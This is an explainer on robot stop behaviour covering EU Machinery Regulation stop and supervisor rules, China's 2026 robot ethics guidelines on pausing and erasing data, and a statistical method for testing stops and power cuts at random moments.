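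The Machinery Regulation's general rules on stopping are stricter than Article 14. Stop controls take priority over start controls. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode and must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A power or network failure must not prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. These rules allow a robot to brake or sit down before its motors lose power, because an abrupt cut might create a new risk, but they don't allow the stop to wait for a file to save.

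For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation adds a remote supervisor, who can stop or start the machine or send it to a safe position, but can't otherwise control it through this function. The supervisor needs to see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. If the camera picture fails, a sensible design would stop the robot without waiting for the supervisor to react.

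The regulation also requires some data to be kept. A machine whose control system changes its own behaviour through learning must record its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these records remain available for a year. A controller with 30 s to save data should write them early.

A factory that changes how a robot stops after buying it may take on legal duties. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and therefore calls for certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must meet the manufacturer's obligations for it. Delaying a stop until the controller has saved its data could qualify if the longer stopping time meant the robot needed new guards. The regulation doesn't cover machines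 designed for the military or for temporary research use in laboratories, so some experimental humanoids fall outside it.

### China's rules on stopping and erasing

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, people must be able to pause, adjust or terminate these robots when necessary. Developers of robots that keep learning must also pay particular attention to how the learning affects human oversight. The warehouse robot that learned to stay indoors is a mild example of such an effect.

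Two days later, China's industry ministry announced a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. This one would require all data on a robot to be irreversibly erased when the robot is scrapped, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The ministry was seeking comments on the proposal to write the standard, so the exact rules don't exist yet. *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports a drafting period of 18 months.

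Erasure protects privacy. A discarded household robot may hold a map of somebody's home and recordings of the family, and the next person to open it could read them. The owner no longer needs the data to resume any work.

Overwriting a file on a flash drive may leave a readable copy of the old version, because the drive writes new data to empty pages. A robot can avoid this problem by encrypting all its data from the first day. Destroying every copy of the key, which may be only 32 bytes long, then makes the data unreadable wherever it is on the drive. The robot should also record in non-volatile memory that an erasure has begun, so that it continues at the next start if the power fails partway through.

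The erase command must also be separate from every stop control, or an operator might destroy a working robot's memory while trying to halt it. After an accident, investigators should copy the log before anyone scraps the robot. Copies on the maker's servers need to be deleted separately.

### Testing at random moments

An engineer who tests a stop by hand tends to press the button at a convenient time, such as when the arm is waiting for a box. Faults are more likely to appear when the gripper is opening or the controller is writing a file. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) therefore recommends withdrawing a robot's authorization at random points and comparing its behaviour with an exit plan that people approved beforehand.

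The plan is necessary because stopping halfway can create risks. Gill-Lakhowal points out that an action can be safe and still be unauthorized. If an operator withdraws permission while the arm is holding box 37, setting the box down gently may be safe, but the arm should do so only if the plan allows it. The engineers should record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the plan.

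On the palletizing arm, a test computer could pick a random moment in the job, press the stop or cut the power through a relay, and then start the checks:

| What to inspect | Measurement | Counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Time and distance until the arm is at rest, and whether the load stays in the gripper | The arm exceeds its limit, drops the box or moves again |
| Data | Checksums of the saved files, and the saved count against the boxes on the pallet | A file mixes old and new values, or a wrong count gives no warning |
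| Restart | What the robot does after the power returns and after somebody releases the button | The arm moves without a start command, or begins at box 1 on a partly filled pallet |

The engineers have to decide what counts as a failure before they begin. Losing the last second of the log may be acceptable, for example, but a wrong box count that the robot treats as correct isn't.

If trials are independent and each has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A robot with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass all 300 trials at most about 5% of the time, so passing them all gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At three minutes per trial, the test takes 15 hours.

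More generally, *n* trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n*. To get below 0.1%, the engineers would need about 3,000 trials. If they split the 300 into 150 emergency stops and 150 power cuts and see no failures, they can conclude only that each kind fails less than about 2% of the time. One failure in all 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the overall rate to about 1.6%.

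These numbers are far too weak for the safety circuit, which should run for decades or centuries between dangerous failures. Engineers have to calculate its reliability from the components and use the random trials mainly to find faults in saving and restarting.

Random trials can also miss a brief weakness. If the box count is vulnerable for one millisecond in every ten seconds, 300 random power cuts have only about a 3% chance of hitting that millisecond even once. The test computer should therefore also aim some extra cuts at the save. If it cuts the power at random within a 10-millisecond window around the vulnerable moment, each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting it, and 50 attempts should hit it about five times. The engineers must count these cuts separately, because they hit the vulnerable moment far more often than real power failures would.

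The trials should also vary the robot's condition. A capacitor bank that passes every trial when new may be too weak after five years, so some trials should use a bank with 30% less capacitance. Others should run with a nearly full disk, the heaviest permitted load and the highest speed. The engineers should also freeze the controller's software and check that the relay still cuts its power after 30 s.

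If a trial fails and the engineers change the program, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different program. The count also goes back to zero after a software update or, if the robot learns, after further training.
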